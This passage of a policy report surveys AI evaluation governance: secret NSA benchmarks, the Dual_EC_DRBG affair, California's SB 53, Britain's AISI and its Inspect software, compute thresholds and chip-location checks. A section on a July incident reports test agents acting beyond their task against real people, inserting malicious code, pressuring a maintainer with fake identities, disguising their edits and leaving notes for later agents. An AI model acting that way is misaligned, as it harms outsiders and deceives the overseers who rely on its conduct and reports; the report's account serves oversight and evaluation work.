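Keeping the tasks in a hacking test secret makes sense because they may reveal flaws that nobody has fixed, and developers could train their models on them. But an agency can withhold the tasks and still publish what the test covers, the number of tasks and the pass mark. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform, launched in July 2026, grades models on data that only the platform provides (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The June order goes further and classifies the threshold itself, although the agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

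A developer therefore cannot tell in advance whether its model will be covered. Under the EU's rule, it can estimate its training compute before it starts and know roughly whether the model will be covered. A test of ability is probably a better measure of danger than compute, but its result is harder to predict, and secrecy makes prediction impossible. One person familiar with the framework told Axios in September that its definition amounts to telling companies they will know a new frontier model when they make one.

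The developer may also be unable to contest the result. In the example, the developer of the model that scored 60% could object that 200 tasks were too few only if it knew the number of tasks and the threshold. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats companies alike or has changed the threshold to favour one.

Secrecy also helps the largest companies. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published. The secrecy does little harm to smaller companies that will never build a covered model, but a start-up that might build one has to guess at security requirements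 that its rivals helped to write.

These problems matter because being a "covered frontier model" may lead to more than an invitation to share the model. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order does not specify what happens to companies that refuse, and that voluntary standards may later become requirements in regulation or government purchasing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The best evidence for this view is GPT-5.6, whose release OpenAI limited under pressure before the framework existed.

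A secret test also has little chance of becoming a standard, because a committee cannot adopt, improve or criticise a method it cannot read. ANSI told its members in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (ANSI, 2026) that the benchmarking process was "of particular relevance" to them, but the NSA's work will not help the American position in SC 42 unless the agency declassifies some of it.

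### The Dual_EC_DRBG affair

The NSA's history with standards gives outsiders a particular reason for distrust. Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. In 2006 NIST published four methods of generating them. One of these methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and used a secret number *s* and two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. It multiplied *s* by *Q* to produce the output and by *P* to produce the next secret number.

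In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever had chosen the points could know a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. That person could recover *sQ* from a single output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for some missing digits, which a computer can do quickly. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and every later output. This required *d*, and nobody could prove that the NSA had it.

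NIST left the generator in place for another six years. In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it completed the withdrawal in 2015. The evidence of a deliberate backdoor is strong, but it remains circumstantial because nobody has published *d*. ISO had also adopted the generator, so a vote of national bodies did not protect against a flaw that only the generator's designer could use.

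NIST responded by making its procedures more open. Outside experts who reviewed the affair in 2014 urged it to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary. In 2016 it adopted rules that commit it to publishing drafts of cryptographic standards for public comment. It also chose new encryption methods, designed to resist quantum computers, through an open competition in which anyone could attack the candidates. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, while NIST was still considering whether to make it a standard.

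These reforms are a good answer for NIST, but they do not apply to a benchmark that the NSA runs. The comparison with Dual_EC_DRBG is imperfect, since a badly chosen threshold would not let the NSA read anyone's messages, but the agency still has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a month of exclusive access to a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful for both. The order also plans a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate patching, which offers some protection, but only for flaws that the NSA chooses to share.

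The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes keeping the tests classified but adding a second assessor from a research centre that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An extra assessor takes time, which is scarce in a 30-day window, and centres that depend on defence contracts may be reluctant to contradict the NSA. The proposal would still be a clear improvement, and publishing the criteria would cost very little.

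### California's route through disclosure

California relies on publication instead. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The developer must then follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

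This gives voluntary standards some legal force. Suppose a developer's framework promises to follow NIST AI 800-2 in its hacking tests. If the developer then publishes a score of 60% with no margin of error, it may have broken the law, although no law requires anyone to follow the guideline. If the framework promises only to "take account of relevant standards", the attorney general has almost nothing to enforce, so a cautious lawyer would advise that wording. Under SB 53, companies take on more legal risk the more exactly they commit themselves, whereas the EU's presumption of conformity rewards them for following a standard exactly. SB 53's main advantage is that anyone can read the frameworks and see which companies have been vague.

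*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, describes the Act as letting companies design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the means to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Among other steps, the report proposes that California increase the number of people able to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also treats the amount of detail in the frameworks as an open question for the state.

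The proposal on incidents responds to a gap in current rules. An OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) reported that existing state laws do not cover the incident. The White House framework also has no process for reporting such incidents publicly. For the frameworks, California could get much of the benefit of a European standard by asking each developer to name the standards it follows, with their versions, and explain any departures.

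## Britain's AI Security Institute and the international network of evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, as the NSA does, but it publishes much of its method and gives its software away. It has no power to make rules, so it can influence how others test AI only if they find its tools and advice useful. In November 2024, AISI listed working with governments and companies on "a set of global standards" as one of its three lines of work.

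### What Inspect does

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. To use it, an evaluator writes a "task" with three main parts. The dataset holds the questions, usually with a correct answer for each. The solver determines how the model works on a question. A simple solver sends the question and collects the reply, while a more elaborate one gives the model tools, such as a command line, and lets it take many steps. The scorer marks the result by looking for the right answer, running a check in code or using another model as a grader.

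A test might consist of 100 hacking problems, each with a hidden password as the goal. The dataset describes the targets. The solver lets the model run commands until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text, and the scorer checks whether the answer contains the password. An evaluator can measure how much ten attempts help by changing only the number of attempts, and can run the same task on another company's model.

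A model that can run commands could damage the computer that runs them, so Inspect can run them in a sandbox, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. The model may be on its developer's servers, and only its actions take place in the sandbox. The evaluator decides what the sandbox can access, including whether it has an internet connection.

Inspect also logs each run in the same format, recording the model's name and settings, the messages and tool calls, the scores and any errors.

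A shared log format helps institutes work out why their scores differ. Suppose a British and a Japanese institute run the same 100 hacking problems on the same model. In both runs the model solves 54 and fails 36, and the sandbox crashes on the other ten. The British institute counts the crashes as failures and reports 54%. The Japanese institute leaves them out and reports 54 out of 90, or 60%. A regulator with only the two scores might think the Japanese testers were better at drawing out the model's abilities. With both logs in one format, either institute can find the ten crashes and recalculate the other's score in minutes.

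Shared logs help less when the tests differ. If one institute lets the model write ten times as much text per problem as the other, the logs will show the difference, but someone has to rerun one of the tests to find out how much it affected the results. The effect can be large. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap on agents' computing power changed their measured ability, and even how fast the frontier appeared to move. Institutes also can't share every log, because others might use a record of a successful attack to repeat it.

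### Is Inspect a de facto standard?

By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code, and a companion collection held more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that would have taken it months to build. It now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, an American non-profit evaluator, has built its cloud testing platform on Inspect. AISI says other government institutions use it too.

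These figures come from AISI and measure activity around the software, not its share of all AI testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, list several national institutes and independent evaluators as users but write only that Inspect "could become" the industry standard. That seems about right, because Inspect is close to a de facto standard among governments and independent evaluators, but the companies that build frontier models can still report results from their own software.

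Inspect benefits from a network effect, since each new user may add evaluations that others can run. But evaluators who prefer another tool lose much less than a shipowner who bought a rival's radio, because they can still test any model they have access to and can write a program to convert their logs. AISI therefore has little power to exclude anyone, and has to keep the software good enough that people keep choosing it.

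A popular tool can spread the same error to many institutes, a risk that a closed tool doesn't create. If a scorer marks "1,000" as wrong because the answer key has "1000", ten institutes using it will all report the same low score, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Evaluators should therefore repeat the most important results with different software, even though this loses some of the convenience that made Inspect popular.

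On 18 June 2026, AISI also released an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working methods that an evaluator needs around Inspect. It has five layers:

| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Running tests that others can reproduce and compare across developers, including tests of agents |
| Isolate | Containing a test according to how risky it is |
| Connect | Controlling and auditing researchers' access to companies' models, and tracking the cost |
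| Run | The machines, data and computing power that researchers work with |
| Scale | Running the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer |

An evaluator can adopt one layer or copy the whole design. The Playbook could spread AISI's practices further than Inspect alone, because a new institute that copies it will also copy decisions about security and record keeping. It helps less with cost, since a small institute would still need a supercomputer for the fifth layer.

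Inspect and its log format depend on a government that may lose interest. If AISI's funding ended, others could keep developing Inspect, because its open-source licence lets anyone copy and change the code. Its creator, JJ Allaire, founded a separate organisation, Meridian Labs, and METR also contributes to the code. But users would lose the body that settles disagreements about changes. One group might count crashes as failures while another left them out, and after a few years "tested with Inspect" would no longer have a single meaning. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect needs sustained government support to become an industry standard. AISI could reduce the risk by handing the log format, which needs to change less often than the software, to an independent foundation or a standards body.

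### The Network

AISI also works through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The new name, in use by February 2026, drops the word "safety", as the American centre did in 2025. It is also more accurate, since members compare ways of measuring AI and do not decide how safe a model has to be. This narrow purpose probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to remain members.

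China is not a member of the Network. Members can still test Chinese models, and in July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of one, Kimi K3, which found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber ability. Chinese laboratories can also download Inspect, just as laboratories in member countries can. But Chinese evaluators do not help decide the Network's methods, so China has less reason to accept results that its rivals produce with them.

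China's absence matters more if the Network's members want to turn their methods into an international standard, because China votes in SC 42. A draft fails there if more than a quarter of the votes are negative. If thirty countries voted for or against a draft, the nine countries in the Network (the tenth member is the EU) could block it together, but they would need fourteen others to pass it. Their governments could not count on all nine votes, because national standards bodies cast them and many of those bodies are independent of government. The Network's own guidance would not count as an international standard under WTO rules unless the Network opened its membership to all WTO members.

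### Three joint tests

The members have run three joint tests, mainly to find out why institutes get different results.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, in November 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucination, which means inventing things when the answer is in a document given to the model. The institutes found that techniques for making the model cheaper to run could affect the results, as could small differences in method.

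The second of these effects is easy to overlook. The model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, too much for a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. At one byte each, they fit in 405 gigabytes but are less precise. Two institutes can therefore test slightly different models under one name without knowing it, so a test report should state which version was used and who hosted it.

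Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, which examined whether models' safeguards work equally well across languages. Institutes from all nine members other than the United States tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Both people and a language model marked the responses. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the marking varied with the language and the type of harm.

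Unreliable grading can make a model look less safe in one language than in another when its behaviour is the same in both. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in both English and Telugu, and the grading model classifies 98% of the English answers correctly but only 88% of the Telugu ones. The grading model will count about 88 refusals in English (90 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.02) but about 80 in Telugu (90 × 0.88 + 10 × 0.12), a difference of eight percentage points. To avoid this, people who speak each language need to check a sample of the grades.

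The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which the institutes tested two models as agents across nine languages and assessed how well models could judge an agent's behaviour. Britain led the other strand, on cybersecurity. The members treated the models' scores as secondary because methods for testing agents were so new.

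Agents are harder to grade than chatbots because their steps matter as well as their results. If an agent books the right hospital appointment but reads another patient's file on the way, a grader who sees only the booking will pass it. To catch the breach, the grader has to read every step, which means far more text and more chances to make a mistake.

### The first best practice document

In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first best practice document, a guide for third-party evaluators, who do not work for the model's developer. The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American guideline on running benchmarks, and adds advice on elicitation and other topics.

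The first part of the document explains how to define an evaluation's purpose and choose benchmarks that fit it. The second covers comparability in how the evaluator generates and scores the model's answers. The third covers elicitation, which the document treats as a process of repeated improvement. The last explains how to run the tests and track results, with advice on logs and finding faults.

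Comparability can conflict with elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give. Suppose an evaluator gives models A and B the same instructions and tools, and they score 50% and 40%. It then spends a week adapting the set-up to each model, and they score 55% and 60%. The common set-up makes the comparison simple but happened to suit A. The adapted set-ups come closer to each model's full ability, but the scores now depend partly on the evaluator's skill. The second pair of scores is more useful to a regulator worried about misuse, because an attacker will also adapt the set-up. Ideally, the evaluator should report both pairs. It should also adjust the set-ups on different problems from those used for the final score, or it will reward a set-up that happens to suit those problems.

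Three members published separate advice alongside the document. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold hazardous material, such as datasets on biological weapons. France's institute suggested that evaluators with little time or money first identify the decision a test will inform, then run light tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute covered tests of whole AI systems, where the outcome depends on the surrounding software and the users as well as the model.

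None of this guidance binds the Network's members or anyone else, so evaluators can ignore whichever parts are expensive to follow. It could acquire some legal force if a developer cited it in its framework under California's SB 53, or if a government required the evaluators it hires to follow it.

### A test that reached real people

AISI lists four subjects for the Network's document, and containing a model during a test is not one of them. Days after AISI published the list, an incident in its own laboratory showed why containment should be included.

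AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) recounts that on 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks for agents to attack, in 122 runs of seven models. To measure the models' full ability, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken a combined 19 actions outside the task against real people and organisations.

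The worst case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. An agent using the model tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and used several invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the change. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

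Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times, and one came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had run 35 times. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is not a reliable estimate of how likely it is to behave this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The conditions were also unusual, and AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

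AISI attributes the incident partly to its own choices. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the problem without going beyond the task. AISI also did not monitor the evaluation as it ran. But these mistakes do not fully explain the incident, since some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the problem as intended.

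Some commentators asked whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise the power of the developers' new tools, according to the legal news service Out-Law. This seems unlikely in AISI's case. The institute sells no models, it disclosed several of its own errors, and GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. A better objection is that the agents may have mistaken the outside world for part of the simulation, and AISI called its early evidence on this "mixed". In October, AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up study and found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

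AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) had reported tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a reassessment of how AISI designs tests and their environments. Most evaluations had resumed. AISI had also said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

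The agents never broke out of their sandbox, which protected AISI's other systems as intended, but AISI had deliberately left them a route to the internet. AISI says this was common practice among evaluators, so a standard based on early 2026 practice would have spread the mistake. AISI also can't simply compare results obtained under its new restrictions with its old ones, because an agent without open internet access may score lower. A standard on elicitation should therefore specify what an agent may access and require the evaluator to report that access with the score.

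### From good practice to formal standards

Britain has also begun to shift its attention from how outsiders test models to how companies develop them. On 22 September 2026 the Prime Minister committed the country to working towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable AI. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out the practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent. It argues that several existing methods of managing risk are no longer adequate for AI, and that some risks now appear while a company is still developing a model, so tests shortly before release would come too late to address them.

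AISI hopes that the practices it works out with developers and others "could later inform formal technical standards", but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". This order is sensible, because a committee will write a better standard for a practice that several companies have already tried. But while the practices are voluntary, companies can decline the expensive parts. Any threat of regulation would have to come from ministers or Parliament.

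### Access without a legal right

AISI's influence rests on having tested the strongest models, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to compel companies to give it access. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. If a developer allows outsiders 30 days with a model before release, a delay that long would leave AISI 13 days to test it.

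Ministers have been slow to legislate. When asked in July 2025 whether it would give AISI statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). By July 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan had told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Narayan also said that AISI already had early access to recent models.

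The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found this inadequate. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises AISI's work as "invaluable" but identifies ten gaps in British law and policy and makes recommendations on each. The gaps include the lack of statutory powers to access models, mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will share a model before release, disclose an incident or act when AISI's assessment differs from their own.

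The case for a legal right to access is strong when a company simply prefers not to cooperate. A statute could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, and would put every developer under the same duty, so companies that cooperate would not be at a disadvantage. It would work less well against a foreign government. The committee itself observes that American and Chinese firms, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction, build most of the leading models. If such a law had been in force in September, an American company would have had to choose between a British duty and a White House request, and it might well have delayed its British release to avoid the choice. Compulsion could also make companies less willing to help AISI in ways that are hard to write into law, such as switching off their filters or explaining how a model works.

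The committee's interest in an international agreement therefore matters as much as its domestic proposals. It has called for evidence on a global AI safety convention for Britain to pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency, when the government also plans to seek its Manchester Compact.

Without early access, AISI would learn about new models later, but it could still test closed models after release, though probably with their filters on. It needs nobody's permission to test open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A lag of that size would do little harm to AISI's work on test methods, which changes more slowly than the models, but much more to its ability to warn banks, power companies and the government about a new model before attackers can use it.

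## Measuring and verifying computing power

AISI can test a closed model before release only if the developer cooperates. Computing power is harder to hide, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, and very few companies make those chips. The EU and California already use training compute to decide which models their rules cover, and the US Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported chips end up. Some researchers want AI companies to record what their chips do. These rules and proposals all depend on agreed methods of counting and checking, which companies currently understand much better than governments do.

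### Estimating training compute

The thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should include only these "active" ones. Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is well above the EU's threshold but about a third of California's.

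An auditor can check such a figure against the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, but in a real training run it might average 40% of that. At this rate, 25,000 chips would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company's records show that the chips were busy for three months, the company needs to account for the extra time.

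Neither method is exact. If the chips averaged 30% of their maximum speed instead of 40%, they would perform only 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same six weeks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept both methods and allow an error of up to 30%. A company could therefore report 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.1 × 10²⁵, and its model would wrongly appear below the threshold.

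### What to include in the total

Suppose the developer then improves the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training software reinforces whatever worked. If this takes another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds California's threshold.

The formula does not work for this stage, because the model generates many attempts but is trained on only some of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the model generates 50 trillion tokens and is trained on a quarter of them, generation takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training takes 3 × 10²⁵. A developer that left out generation would report a total of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its model would fall outside the law. The law would cover the same model if generation were counted.

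SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". For reinforcement learning, the most natural reading includes the computing used to generate the model's attempts as well as the computing used to train on them, but the statute does not state this explicitly. The AI Act's preamble counts computing used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by another model).

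SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data. A company might use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate synthetic training data with a large model, then 1 × 10²⁵ to train a smaller model on it. The smaller model's total is 3 × 10²⁵ if generating the data counts and 1 × 10²⁵ if it does not. Neither total includes the computation used to train the large model, although much of the smaller model's ability came from that training.

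A developer's computing total depends on whether discarded training runs count. If it trains three versions of a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and releases the best one, the total is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP counting only the released version, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ counting all three. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, has published a counting method that focuses on the computation behind the finished model and leaves out abandoned branches. This method benefits the Forum's members, but it is also the better rule. The failed versions may have taught the engineers something, but they added nothing to the released model, and counting them would make a wasteful company look more dangerous than an efficient one.

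Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with the same compute would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. The original developer is still responsible for its own version, but that does little to address a dangerous ability added by the modification.

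California may have a wider gap, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. If one company releases a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and another adds 0.2 × 10²⁶, the total exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, but each company could argue that it never used that much.

A short technical standard could settle most of these questions, and it would be easier to write than a standard for evaluation because the arithmetic is not in dispute. Companies should help write it, since they know how training works, but a government should make the final decision on what to count because each exclusion exempts some models from the law.

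### Whether compute is worth counting

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that this lets more developers reach that level and also lets each developer get more from the same investment, so the largest investors may stay ahead even as older capabilities spread.

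A fixed threshold therefore covers leading developers more reliably than those following them. If efficiency triples each year, matching a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP next year, which is below California's threshold. The leaders' newest models will probably still be above it. Failing to cover the followers is a serious weakness if one of them releases an open model.

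Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute when people run it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that rapid growth in this use of compute could undermine rules that rely on training compute. For example, extra attempts at each problem can greatly raise a model's score without changing its training compute. The report finds the effects less clear when developers use the extra compute during training. For instance, they might let a model reason at length and then train its successor to reach the same answers quickly, which makes the rule on synthetic data more important.

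Still, compute has practical advantages over tests of ability. Developers can predict it, unlike their results on the NSA's secret benchmark, and a regulator can check it from chip records without seeing the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, also points out that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed. A benchmark can miss these abilities because it covers only the dangers its designers thought of, but a compute threshold can still bring the model to a regulator's attention.

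Compute works better as a first filter than as a final test. The AI Act treats it roughly this way. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, the Commission can designate a model below it, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The threshold should be somewhat low, because a dangerous model below it may get no scrutiny, while a harmless model above it creates some paperwork for its developer.

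### Locating a chip by signal delay

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believes computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Officials can check whether a chip is still in the country it was sold to by visiting the data centre or, in principle, by measuring how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

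A trusted "landmark" server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, the signal cannot have travelled more than 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. For a server in Singapore, the nearest part of China is the island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so a reply in 3 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in China.

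A slow reply reveals much less about where the chip is. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, from Singapore itself to southern China, because a congested network can delay a message even from a nearby chip. Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. The method is therefore good at confirming that an honest customer's chips are where they should be, provided the secret key is safe and a landmark server is close by. It works less well near a border, such as in northern Vietnam, where even a quick reply to a server in Hanoi might not show whether the chip is in Vietnam or China.

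A chip with no internet connection will not reply. It could be in a smuggler's data centre, in a warehouse or broken, so a rule has to specify how long a chip may go without replying before someone investigates.

Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and train a model on them from Beijing. The Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November, arguing that customers could otherwise use data centres in third countries to bypass its restrictions, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nor does location show who owns the company that bought the chip. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that both buyers were Chinese-owned. A location check would not have flagged their chips as long as they stayed in California.

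### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' record of the bill, *Chip Security Act*.

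Supporters of the Chip Security Act then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Act, which was not yet law, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

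The version that the committee approved in March does not require signal checks. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provision in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lets the Secretary choose among on-site audits, certification by an American company that has kept continuous control of the chips, signal checks through a landmark server, and other mechanisms that the Secretary accepts.

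The March text limits this duty to what is practicable with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so chipmakers would not have to invent new techniques within a year. This limit may also tie the requirement to the methods of late 2026, although location checks are likely to improve quickly once companies have to use them.

Audits are simpler than signal checks, but they can work well. If 200 of the 10,000 chips at a site are missing and an inspector looks for 100 of the 10,000, chosen at random by serial number, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). But the inspector has to arrive with little warning. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that the text specifies only "periodic" audits, which a dishonest company could prepare for.

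The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats this from an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Foster's account alone is weak evidence, because he has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's conduct since then is better evidence for it.

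### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring tool for its customers. On 30 November 2026, three days before chief executive Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, the company made the tool compulsory for emerging cloud providers outside the United States. A small program on the customer's servers collects data on the health, integrity and inventory of the GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence estimates the chips' locations from these data, signal delays and other measurements. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. IANS reports that the Commerce Department's export office will use the results in its audits.

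So a version of location checking is feasible, and Nvidia can require it by contract without a law. But 100,000 GPUs is a small fraction of what Nvidia has sold, and a program on a customer's server can be trusted only if whoever controls the server can be. The industry association's doubts are more reasonable if they concern a mechanism that has to resist a determined smuggler. Even an imperfect tool makes smuggling harder, though, because if a provider bought 10,000 chips and only 9,400 report their location, an auditor can ask about the other 600.

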